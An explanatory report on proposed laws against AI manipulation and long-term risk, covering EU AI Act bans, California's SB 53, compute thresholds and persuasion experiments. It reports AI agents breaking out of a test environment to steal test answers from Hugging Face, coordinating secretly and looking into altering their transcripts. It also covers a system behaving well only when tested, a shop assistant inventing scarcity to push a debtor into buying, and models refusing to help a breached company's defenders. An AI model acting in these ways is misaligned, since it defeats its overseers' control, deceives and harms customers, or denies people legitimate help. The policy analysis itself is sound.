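# Rules for AI systems against manipulation and long-term risk: what has been proposed and what it would require

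## What would a rule against AI manipulation or long-term risk regulate?

Since 2023, governments, legislators, researchers and AI companies have put forward rules to address two dangers of artificial intelligence. The first is that AI systems will manipulate people, for instance into giving up their savings or adopting a political view. The second is that advanced systems will contribute to mass deaths, give a few people lasting power or escape human control. Some of these rules are laws in force in the European Union and in American states. Others are bills before the US Congress or drafts that no legislature has taken up. Most concern general-purpose AI models, which can write, translate, program, hold a conversation and do many other tasks, and which companies build into many products. Lawmakers, philosophers and engineers use the same words for different things, so comparing the rules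 requires defining some terms.

### Persuasion, deception, coercion, manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes or does through any communication, including honest reasons and evidence. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or subverting a person's ability to decide for themselves. Suppose a patient hesitates to take a drug he needs. His doctor may lay out the evidence, which is rational persuasion. She may invent a trial result, which is deception. She may threaten to stop treating him, which is coercion, since no reasonable person in his position would still refuse. Or she may let him see that she will be upset if he refuses, so that he gives in to avoid upsetting her. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King classed a case like this last one as manipulation in an early study of informed consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's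 *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses their account along with several rival ones.

Philosophers have not agreed on what the doctor's displeasure has in common with other things people call manipulation. The obvious answer is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising (at least as popular accounts imagine them) but excludes guilt trips and nagging, which the target thinks about before giving in. Taken loosely, to mean any non-rational influence, it includes graphic warnings about smoking and a good suit at a job interview. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which describes misdirection well but is a poor fit for peer pressure, since people usually notice it. Accounts based on trickery explain how Iago manipulates Othello but have trouble explaining nagging, and accounts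 based on pressure have the opposite problem.

*Manipulation in politics* (Noggle 2021) treats manipulation as a form of power and considers it both important and difficult to distinguish from persuasion, coercion and physical force. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) observes that manipulation is everywhere in ordinary life but still poorly understood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen denies that manipulation has a clear boundary and argues that influences resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees.

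It is hard to say where legitimate influence ends, even in small matters. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when the surgeon says that 90% survive it than when she says that 10% die. Defenders of such framing point out that she has to state the figure one way or the other. Critics reply that unavoidable influence does not excuse deliberate influence, just as the inevitable bumping in a crowded subway car does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing door. Every chatbot answer raises the same problem as the surgeon's, because some fact has to come first.

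The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The report, a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, adds that researchers dispute how to identify manipulation. A statute with this wording would cover a sales bot that conceals whom it works for, but it might not cover a companion chatbot that openly pleads with a lonely user not to log off.

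Another difficulty is that many definitions require an intent to manipulate, and a company that trains a product to hold people's attention may have no such intent. Michael Klenk's account requires only that the influencer disregard whether the method gives the target any reasons. Under that account, a developer could manipulate its users through carelessness, which is probably closer to how much of the harm would happen.

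Lawmakers may be able to regulate manipulation without settling how to define it. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who doubts that a precise definition is possible, has proposed a legal right against certain forms of manipulation. He argues that an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms that governments ought to regulate. But a loose definition may also cover good uses. Bengio and colleagues expect that measures against manipulation will probably curtail some beneficial educational, emotional and commercial applications.

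### Long-term risk, and where manipulation comes into it

Long-term risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass casualties, lasting concentration of power or the loss of human control. "Long-term" refers to how long the consequences would last; the event could come soon. Statutes tend to define the risk more narrowly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) leaves concentration of power out of its definition of "catastrophic risk", which is roughly a foreseeable risk that one of the most capable models contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

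Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. For this to happen, they say, a system would need the capabilities to undermine control and a tendency to use them that way, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that systems will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour first. People could also lose control more slowly and passively, by relying on AI for more and more decisions.

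Sources use the phrase "systemic risk" differently. In the EU's AI Act, it means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that arise from widespread use of AI across society and the economy, such as effects on jobs.

Manipulation connects with long-term risk in two ways. First, people can use AI to manipulate others on a large scale, because it can hold many conversations at once and adapt each to its target. Criminals can use it to extract money or passwords, and political actors can use it to spread extremist views. Second, a model that could mislead or persuade the engineers, testers and managers who decide whether it gets more access or gets switched off would weaken the main safeguard against losing control of it. Bengio and colleagues therefore list persuasion and deception among the capabilities relevant to loss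 of control. California law covers part of this second risk. Developers must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A rule written for one of these connections may not address the other. For example, a ban on deceiving consumers would not protect an engineer inside the company, and a duty to report deception of the developer would not protect consumers from a deceptive companion app.

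### From chips to shareholders

Building an AI system starts with chips and data centres. Chip makers sell the specialised processors, and cloud companies rent out time on them. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, collects and cleans vast amounts of text, images or sound. It then pre-trains the model, which processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Bengio and colleagues.

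The result is a base model, which the developer then fine-tunes by training it further on narrower data or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. Fine-tuning is especially relevant to manipulation because, if the reward depends on whether people liked an answer, the model may learn to manipulate them.

Next the developer combines the model with other parts, such as a chat window, filters and web access, to make a usable system. GPT-5 is a model, for example, and ChatGPT is a system. The company can then use the system itself, for instance to write code or help with AI research. This is called internal deployment, and it can happen before a public release or without one. Some developers release a model by keeping the weights and giving customers access over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and cannot take the copies back afterward. Deployers then use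 the system for their own purposes, such as a shop that builds its customer service bot on another company's model. Developers usually keep monitoring and updating what they have released.

In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) sort the possible targets of regulation into seven stages: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, supporting platforms and end users. They note that interventions further upstream are less targeted. A limit on chips, for example, affects both fraudsters and cancer researchers, while a rule for companion apps affects neither.

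Their map leaves out the owners of AI companies, but the law can also act on ownership. Shareholders normally elect the directors, and the directors oversee the managers who decide what to train and when to release it. A legislature could change who holds the shares and votes without regulating the models themselves.

### The instruments

At any of these points, a legislature can choose between different tools. A prohibition makes an act or product illegal outright. The EU forbids certain manipulative uses of AI, and in the US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. A licensing rule makes an act illegal until an authority approves it. The US requires such approval for exports of advanced chips to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by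 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then.

Disclosure rules leave a company free to act but require it to publish or hand over information. Developers that California law defines as large must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models. Audit rules also require an outsider to check the company's claims. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, among the leading ideas in Congress. The voluntary accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 also provides for external auditors. Incident reporting rules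 apply after something has gone wrong. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The phrase "kill switch" can refer to two different shutdown powers. Some members of Congress want certain companies to keep the ability to stop their own systems. Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk, which is a much larger transfer of power. The group also asks for liability rules, which make someone pay after a harm in the hope that companies will be careful beforehand. Under public shareholding, the state or a public fund owns part of an AI company and receives any dividends and votes that come with the shares.

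The dispute over how to define manipulation matters more for some of these tools than for others. A court that applies a prohibition or awards damages has to decide whether manipulation took place, so it needs a workable definition. Auditors and readers of incident reports can use a rougher one, and an official who licenses chip exports does not need one.

### How a compute threshold works

Legislators who want to regulate only the most capable models need some way to pick them out, preferably before anyone has used them. Their usual device is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one elementary piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A common approximation is

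FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly its weights, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the algorithm works out how to correct the error. The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Some recent designs use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count.

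Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model's training compute is 3.6 times the EU's threshold for the most capable models, which is 10^25 operations, but only 36% of California's threshold of 10^26. To exceed California's threshold with a model of the same size, the developer would need to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

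PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the European Commission's guidelines in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula. One can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the hours the chips ran by the speed they actually achieved. In another example from the guidelines, a model that took 370,000 hours of chip time comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

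Under Article 51 in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, a model above the 10^25 threshold is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities", the property that puts it in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can also place a model in that class by decision, and it can amend the threshold as technology changes. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a lower threshold of 10^23 helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, provided that the model can generate language, or images or video from text.

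California defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can cross the threshold by improving a model it already has. The heavier duties apply only to developers of these models whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million.

### From 2023 to December 2026

Governments held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, two weeks after the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Curl and Rozenshtein count over 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. California's governor approved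 Senate Bill 53 on 29 September of that year. In 2026 the EU amended its Act but kept the 10^25 threshold. Members of Congress worked on federal bills that year, including the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting in November to add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build new ones. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The Associated Press reported in early December that lawmakers had still not agreed on which ideas could go into a final federal law, or on whether it should preempt (displace) state laws.

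## What evidence of manipulation and lost control lies behind the proposals?

Legislators and campaigners who argue for these rules cite experiments in which chatbots try to change people's minds. They also cite a series of incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did things nobody had authorised. The most serious was a break-in at the company Hugging Face. The experiments have large samples but low stakes. The break-in did real damage, but much of what the public knows about it comes from the company whose agents were responsible.

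### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them toward one side, and then rated the statement again. In the average condition, their final ratings differed by 9.4 points from those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

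Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding about 1.6 points. How companies fine-tuned their models mattered more. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers would expect a gain of only 3.2 points from a model with a hundred times the compute of the largest ones then available.

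They also tried to make models more persuasive. First they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a given reply would shift someone's opinion. Then, at every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points from the same method. Training the Llama models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference.

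The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. It moved people by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.6 when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners, appealing to the listener's own moral values and the long, sympathetic conversations known as deep canvassing, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, which counts against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by tailoring its arguments to each of them.

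The persuasive models all made many factual claims, and many of the extra claims were wrong. An automated fact-checker, which largely agreed with professional human fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims across all the conversations as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the source of the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

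### Chatbots against debaters and fundraisers

A chatbot could shift opinions by 10 points and still be less persuasive than a good human advocate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, comparing commercial models with people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations in all. They gave the human side several advantages. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinal of a major international competition, chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best persuader in most groups won £1,000.

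| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans (points) | Lead of the AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for a second round after two four-hour sessions of practising against the AI and looking at what it would have written in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

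The AI's lead seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at spotting errors. Their judgments of whether their partner had lied were almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

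In the last experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to Save the Children after chatting with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with a control group, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. This is good evidence that the effect extends beyond survey answers, although people part more easily with a pound a researcher has just given them than with their savings.

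The format also favored the AI, because everyone typed, nobody could paste in a prepared answer, and the persuaders didn't know the people they were trying to persuade. A canvasser on a doorstep, or a friend, might do better.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring manipulation directly, which neither of these earlier studies set out to do. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, tested their own company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm lies in the attempt to manipulate, because it fails to respect the target's ability to decide. Outcome harm occurs if the attempt works and the target ends up believing or doing something against their own interests. If a sales bot invents a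 deadline to push a bad investment, the customer suffers a process harm even if she ignores it, and an outcome harm as well if she buys and loses her money.

To measure the process, the researchers counted eight kinds of manipulative cue in the model's replies:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups of people
- making someone doubt their surroundings
- making someone doubt their own perception
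- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers used a second language model to count such cues, after comparing its judgements with human ones, and counted them only in the conversations about public policy. Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when they told it to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

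The researchers measured whether participants changed their minds and then acted on it. Some people discussed a policy and could then sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. Others divided money between two investment funds or chose between two food supplements, and could then stake some of their bonus on the choice. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned at the end. A control group read cards favouring one side instead of talking to an AI.

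The version of Gemini told to manipulate used manipulative cues three times as often as the other version, but mostly it was not much more successful at changing people's minds, which suggests that the cues were not what changed them. On public policy, both versions beat the cards on three of the four measures and did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening views people already held, but no better at reversing them or at getting people to stake money. On supplements, the version not told to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the cards in that task, which they presented as focus-group reviews, were unusually convincing.

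Individual cues also had mixed results. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those that maligned other people were more likely to. These are correlations, and they were not corrected for the number of comparisons, so they should be treated as leads for further research. Participants in India also responded differently from those in Britain and America in 22 of 24 comparisons.

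The outcome measure has an important limitation for lawmakers because it counts everyone who changed their mind, including those who had heard a good argument. The researchers therefore call it "persuasive efficacy". They also could not ethically cause the kinds of harm a law would usually address, such as people losing their savings or stopping their medicine.

### Reasons to doubt that the effects matter

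Even if every number above is right, AI persuasion could still be a minor problem, partly because its effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again after five to ten months. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The researchers also gave people in the charity experiment a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months. Those who had talked to the AI did not donate detectably more of it than the others.

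Another reason is that participants were paid to take part. Few people outside a study would spend fifteen minutes arguing with a chatbot about housing policy. Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, which suggests they didn't find the conversations too tedious. However, they had signed up to answer questions online. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, for mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

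The reply to both points is that people use chatbots repeatedly. Hundreds of millions use them every week, so a company that wanted to push an opinion would already have an audience. A shift of two points on a 100-point scale would be negligible from one leaflet, but it might matter from a product that someone consults every day. Nobody has run a long enough experiment to know whether small effects add up over repeated conversations.

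The sceptic's best objection is to the word "manipulation", because the most effective technique in these experiments was giving people facts and evidence, which is the opposite of manipulation on most definitions. Someone who hears 37 claims about a policy, most of them true, may come away better informed.

In the 2026 study the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so the results can't show what happens when people know. A rapid stream of claims may also be hard to check or even absorb. Drafting a dozen replies and sending the most persuasive one takes no account of whether that reply is true or gives the listener a good reason. Michael Klenk describes manipulation as carelessness about reasons, so on his account this could count as manipulation even when the chosen reply is accurate. Overall, the experiments are strong evidence that chatbots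 can persuade people in writing, but much weaker evidence that they do so by manipulating them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The evidence about control comes from a security breach. In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its network. The breach affected some internal databases and service credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its own models had carried out the breach.

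OpenAI was testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could carry out cyberattacks. To measure their full ability, it made them less likely to refuse and left off the filters it applies to public products. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. Instead they reached the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI says all the evidence suggests that they were only after the answers.

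Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI deactivated the prototype. OpenAI also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services during the incident, but it reported no evidence of a wider effect on those services. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agents had compromised a customer of Modal, another company.

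On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The outside researchers could do little to explain that failure because OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported. They found that the agents had used a secret message board to coordinate the attack. About a fifth of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in manipulating evidence, Techzine reports, and several looked into how to alter the transcripts of their own activity. This is the closest the incident comes to manipulation, since false transcripts would mislead the people responsible for supervising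 the agents.

The incident clearly met two of Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for losing control of AI: the agents were capable enough to escape this particular environment, and OpenAI had given them the opportunity. The evidence for the third, a tendency to undermine control, is harder to interpret because OpenAI had asked the models to attack things and had weakened their inclination to refuse. People also regained control within days. In Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), Matt Suiche, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, says his firm's agents already got similar results without the latest models, and Katie Moussouris, a security executive, says she expects more such breaches.

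If Suiche is right that older models can do the same, more organisations can make the same mistake. Branch, who wants Congress to set enforceable standards, stresses that OpenAI chose the test's objective and chose to run it without the usual safeguards. On that view, the incident is mainly evidence of how companies behave when nobody checks their precautions, and it would support regulation even if the models had no tendency to resist control.

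Within days of the incident, a bipartisan group in the House proposed independent security audits, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Another bill followed in September, after further testing incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that an advocacy group has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

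### What a rule would have to catch

A rule against mass persuasion could not rely on a compute threshold alone. The small Llama model took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly a thirteenth of the EU's threshold for the most capable models and less than a hundredth of California's. When another copy of GPT-4o helped choose its replies, it was as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o that had taken about 50 times as much compute. The researchers had fine-tuned the helper through OpenAI's service, so a duty on OpenAI to check what its customers train might have caught this case. That duty would not catch someone who managed to do the same with downloaded models.

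Requiring chatbots to be accurate would deal with the false claims, but it probably wouldn't make them much less persuasive. Limiting the length and speed of their messages removed their advantage over the debaters, but it would also make them worse at useful tasks such as explaining a tax form.

Lawmakers have to decide whether to regulate manipulative techniques, the harm they cause, or both. A rule against manipulative cues would cover appeals to fear even when they fail, and developers could test for such cues before release. A rule that applied only after someone was harmed would miss failed attempts, and a court would have to determine whether manipulation or an honest argument had changed the victim's mind. Under either rule, developers would learn little from a test on British voters about how the same model behaves with investors in India.

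A rule that applied only from public release would have come too late for the Hugging Face incident, because the agents escaped during an internal test and OpenAI never intended to release one of the models. Protections for OpenAI's customers would not have helped the main victim, which was another company. A rule would need to cover the warning signs in the weeks before the breach and give outside investigators more than a seven-day window. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Since some agents showed interest in altering their transcripts, developers would have to keep them where the agents cannot reach them.

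Rules on safeguards would also need to let defenders use AI models for security work. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the attack because leading American models could not distinguish its security team from an attacker and refused to help.

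## Which kinds of manipulation does European law forbid?

Eight bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 February 2025, and two of them concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) forbids AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to push people into harmful decisions. Article 5(1)(b) forbids systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Each ban applies only if a system meets all of several conditions, so manipulation alone is not enough to break either one.

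Much of the wording is open to interpretation. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets each condition, with dozens of examples. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators and companies have little other guidance.

### Who has to comply

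The bans cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A company places a system on the market when it first supplies it in the EU, whether or not customers pay and whether they download it or use it online. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use or starts using one it built for itself. "Use" means any later use, including misuse the seller prohibited.

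Both providers and deployers have to comply. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. Companies outside the EU also have to comply if they supply systems there or if someone there uses the output. The European Commission expects the provider of a general-purpose chatbot to build in safeguards against any manipulation it can reasonably foresee and to forbid manipulative uses in its terms. Deployers must not bypass those safeguards.

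The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, so a company may test manipulative techniques in its laboratory, but the exemption does not cover tests on the public in real-world conditions. Systems used only for military or national security purposes are also exempt, as are people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, unless they are committing crimes. Open-source systems are not exempt from these bans.

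### Harmful manipulation: Article 5(1)(a)

The Act names three kinds of technique without defining them. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, such as an image shown too briefly to notice or a spoken message hidden under other sounds. The European Commission also counts misdirection as subliminal, where a system draws someone's attention to one thing so that they miss another. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, usually by exploiting a bias or a weakness. One example is background sound that makes users anxious. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam.

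The Commission's original draft of the Act mentioned only subliminal techniques. Amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of the other two, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Without them, the ban would have missed almost everything chatbots did in the persuasion experiments, because people could read every word.

The European Commission does not require a human purpose for a technique to count as "purposefully" manipulative. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because its training rewarded answers that influenced people. The ban does not apply to incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. A chatbot that makes up a fact by mistake is probably not using a deceptive technique, at least if the provider warned users about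 errors, added safeguards and did not intend it for sensitive settings such as health or elections.

The technique must have either the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. For example, a wellness chatbot might push some users to exercise without rest or water, even though its maker wants them to be healthy. If the maker could have foreseen that someone would have a heart attack and took no precautions, the ban still applies. The Act therefore doesn't require intent, unlike many philosophical definitions of manipulation.

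An AI system materially distorts behaviour when it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. In the Commission's reading, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might be affecting the choice. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, a test taken from consumer law. They have to show only that the technique was likely to change behaviour, not that it did. If a system tailors its manipulation so closely to individuals that the average reaction is not a useful guide, authorities may consider the effect on one particular person instead.

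Finally, someone must suffer significant harm as a result, or be reasonably likely to, whether it is the person whose behaviour the system distorted or somebody else. The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Authorities weigh how severe it is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the victims are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally do not qualify. The European Commission adds that the effect on each individual must be significant, however many people are affected. On that reading, a total loss of €10,000 may be significant harm if one person loses it in repeated amounts of €10, but not if a thousand people lose €10 each.

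One of the Commission's examples of a deceptive technique is a system that recognises when people are testing it, behaves well until the test is over and then goes back to what it was doing. The Commission considers this deceptive because it defeats human oversight, and says that the ban in Article 5(1)(a) may apply if significant harm is reasonably likely. This is the closest Article 5(1)(a) comes to dealing with loss of control. But testing and development are exempt, so the ban does not apply at the stage when developers would most want to catch such a system.

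### Exploiting vulnerability: Article 5(1)(b)

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a "specific social or economic situation", if this distorts their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban applies whatever technique the system uses. It also does not require the system to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, because these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability. A sales pitch with no false statements could therefore break the ban. The European Commission gives the examples of an algorithm that directs advertisements for predatory loans to people in poor postcodes and a toy that gives children digital rewards for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects.

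A "specific social or economic situation" is harder to identify than old age or disability. The term covers people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities. The Commission says that temporary situations such as unemployment, over-indebtedness and migration status may also count. Loneliness does not count, because it can happen to anyone. To act against a system that exploits lonely people, an authority would have to use Article 5(1)(a), which would require it to identify a forbidden technique and show that the technique impaired those people's decisions.

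The system must also exploit the vulnerability. Advertising to people based on their phone model or how often they travel does not count, even though both are related to income. A system that treats poor people worse because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them either. It does count as exploitation if the company does nothing despite knowing that its system unlawfully discriminates against poor people and is likely to do them significant harm.

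### Persuasion that remains lawful

The European Commission separates persuasion from manipulation mainly by how open the influence is. Someone who persuades may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but gives accurate information and leaves the other person able to weigh it. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the target's expense.

Personalised advertising is therefore lawful in itself, and a shop can use AI to show running shoes to runners. In the Commission's view, it can become unlawful if the shop secretly infers customers' emotions and offers them something expensive when they are most likely to give in, though the ban still requires significant harm. A language app may use subliminal techniques to help people learn faster if it tells them so and they freely agree.

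These examples are fairly easy because in each one someone either hides the method or discloses it. Open pressure is harder to judge. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, extend the ban to influence that people notice but cannot control or resist. The guidelines offer little help in telling pressure that a person cannot resist from pressure they would rather not face. Nagging and guilt trips pose the same problem for philosophers.

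### The last sofa in the warehouse

Suppose a customer called Nadia asks the AI assistant on a Lyon furniture shop's website about sofas. She asks twice about paying in instalments and mentions that a debt collector keeps calling, so the assistant infers that she is in debt. Its training rewarded it for sales, and it has learned that people who are short of money buy sooner when they fear missing a bargain. It tells her that the €1,400 sofa she likes is the last one and that the price goes up at midnight. The warehouse has sixty, and the price has not changed all year. Nadia buys the sofa on credit.

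The shop uses an AI system in the EU, so it has to comply as a deployer. If it commissioned the assistant and runs it under its own name, it is also the provider.

The technique is deceptive because the assistant gave her false information. The shop might say that the assistant made a mistake about the stock. That would be hard to believe if the shop's records show that the assistant invents shortages mostly for people who seem to be in debt. It would not matter that nobody at the shop planned this.

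The assistant lied to Nadia to hurry the sale, so its objective was to distort her behaviour, and the lie probably had that effect too. She did not know that she could wait a week, compare prices or talk to the debt collector first. An authority could ask whether the lie was likely to make an average customer in her position buy when they would otherwise have waited. It would not have to prove what Nadia herself would have done.

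The last question is whether the harm was serious enough. If Nadia had bought a €15 cushion, the case would almost certainly fail on this point. But for someone who already cannot pay what she owes, a €1,400 debt can lead to missed payments, fees and further borrowing. The shop could argue that the harm was reversible because EU law generally lets people return online purchases within 14 days, but Nadia has no reason to return the sofa if she does not know that the assistant deceived her. The shop could also argue that she would have defaulted anyway. The European Commission excludes harm from outside causes that a company could neither foresee nor control, but this assistant had worked out that she was in debt before it lied to her.

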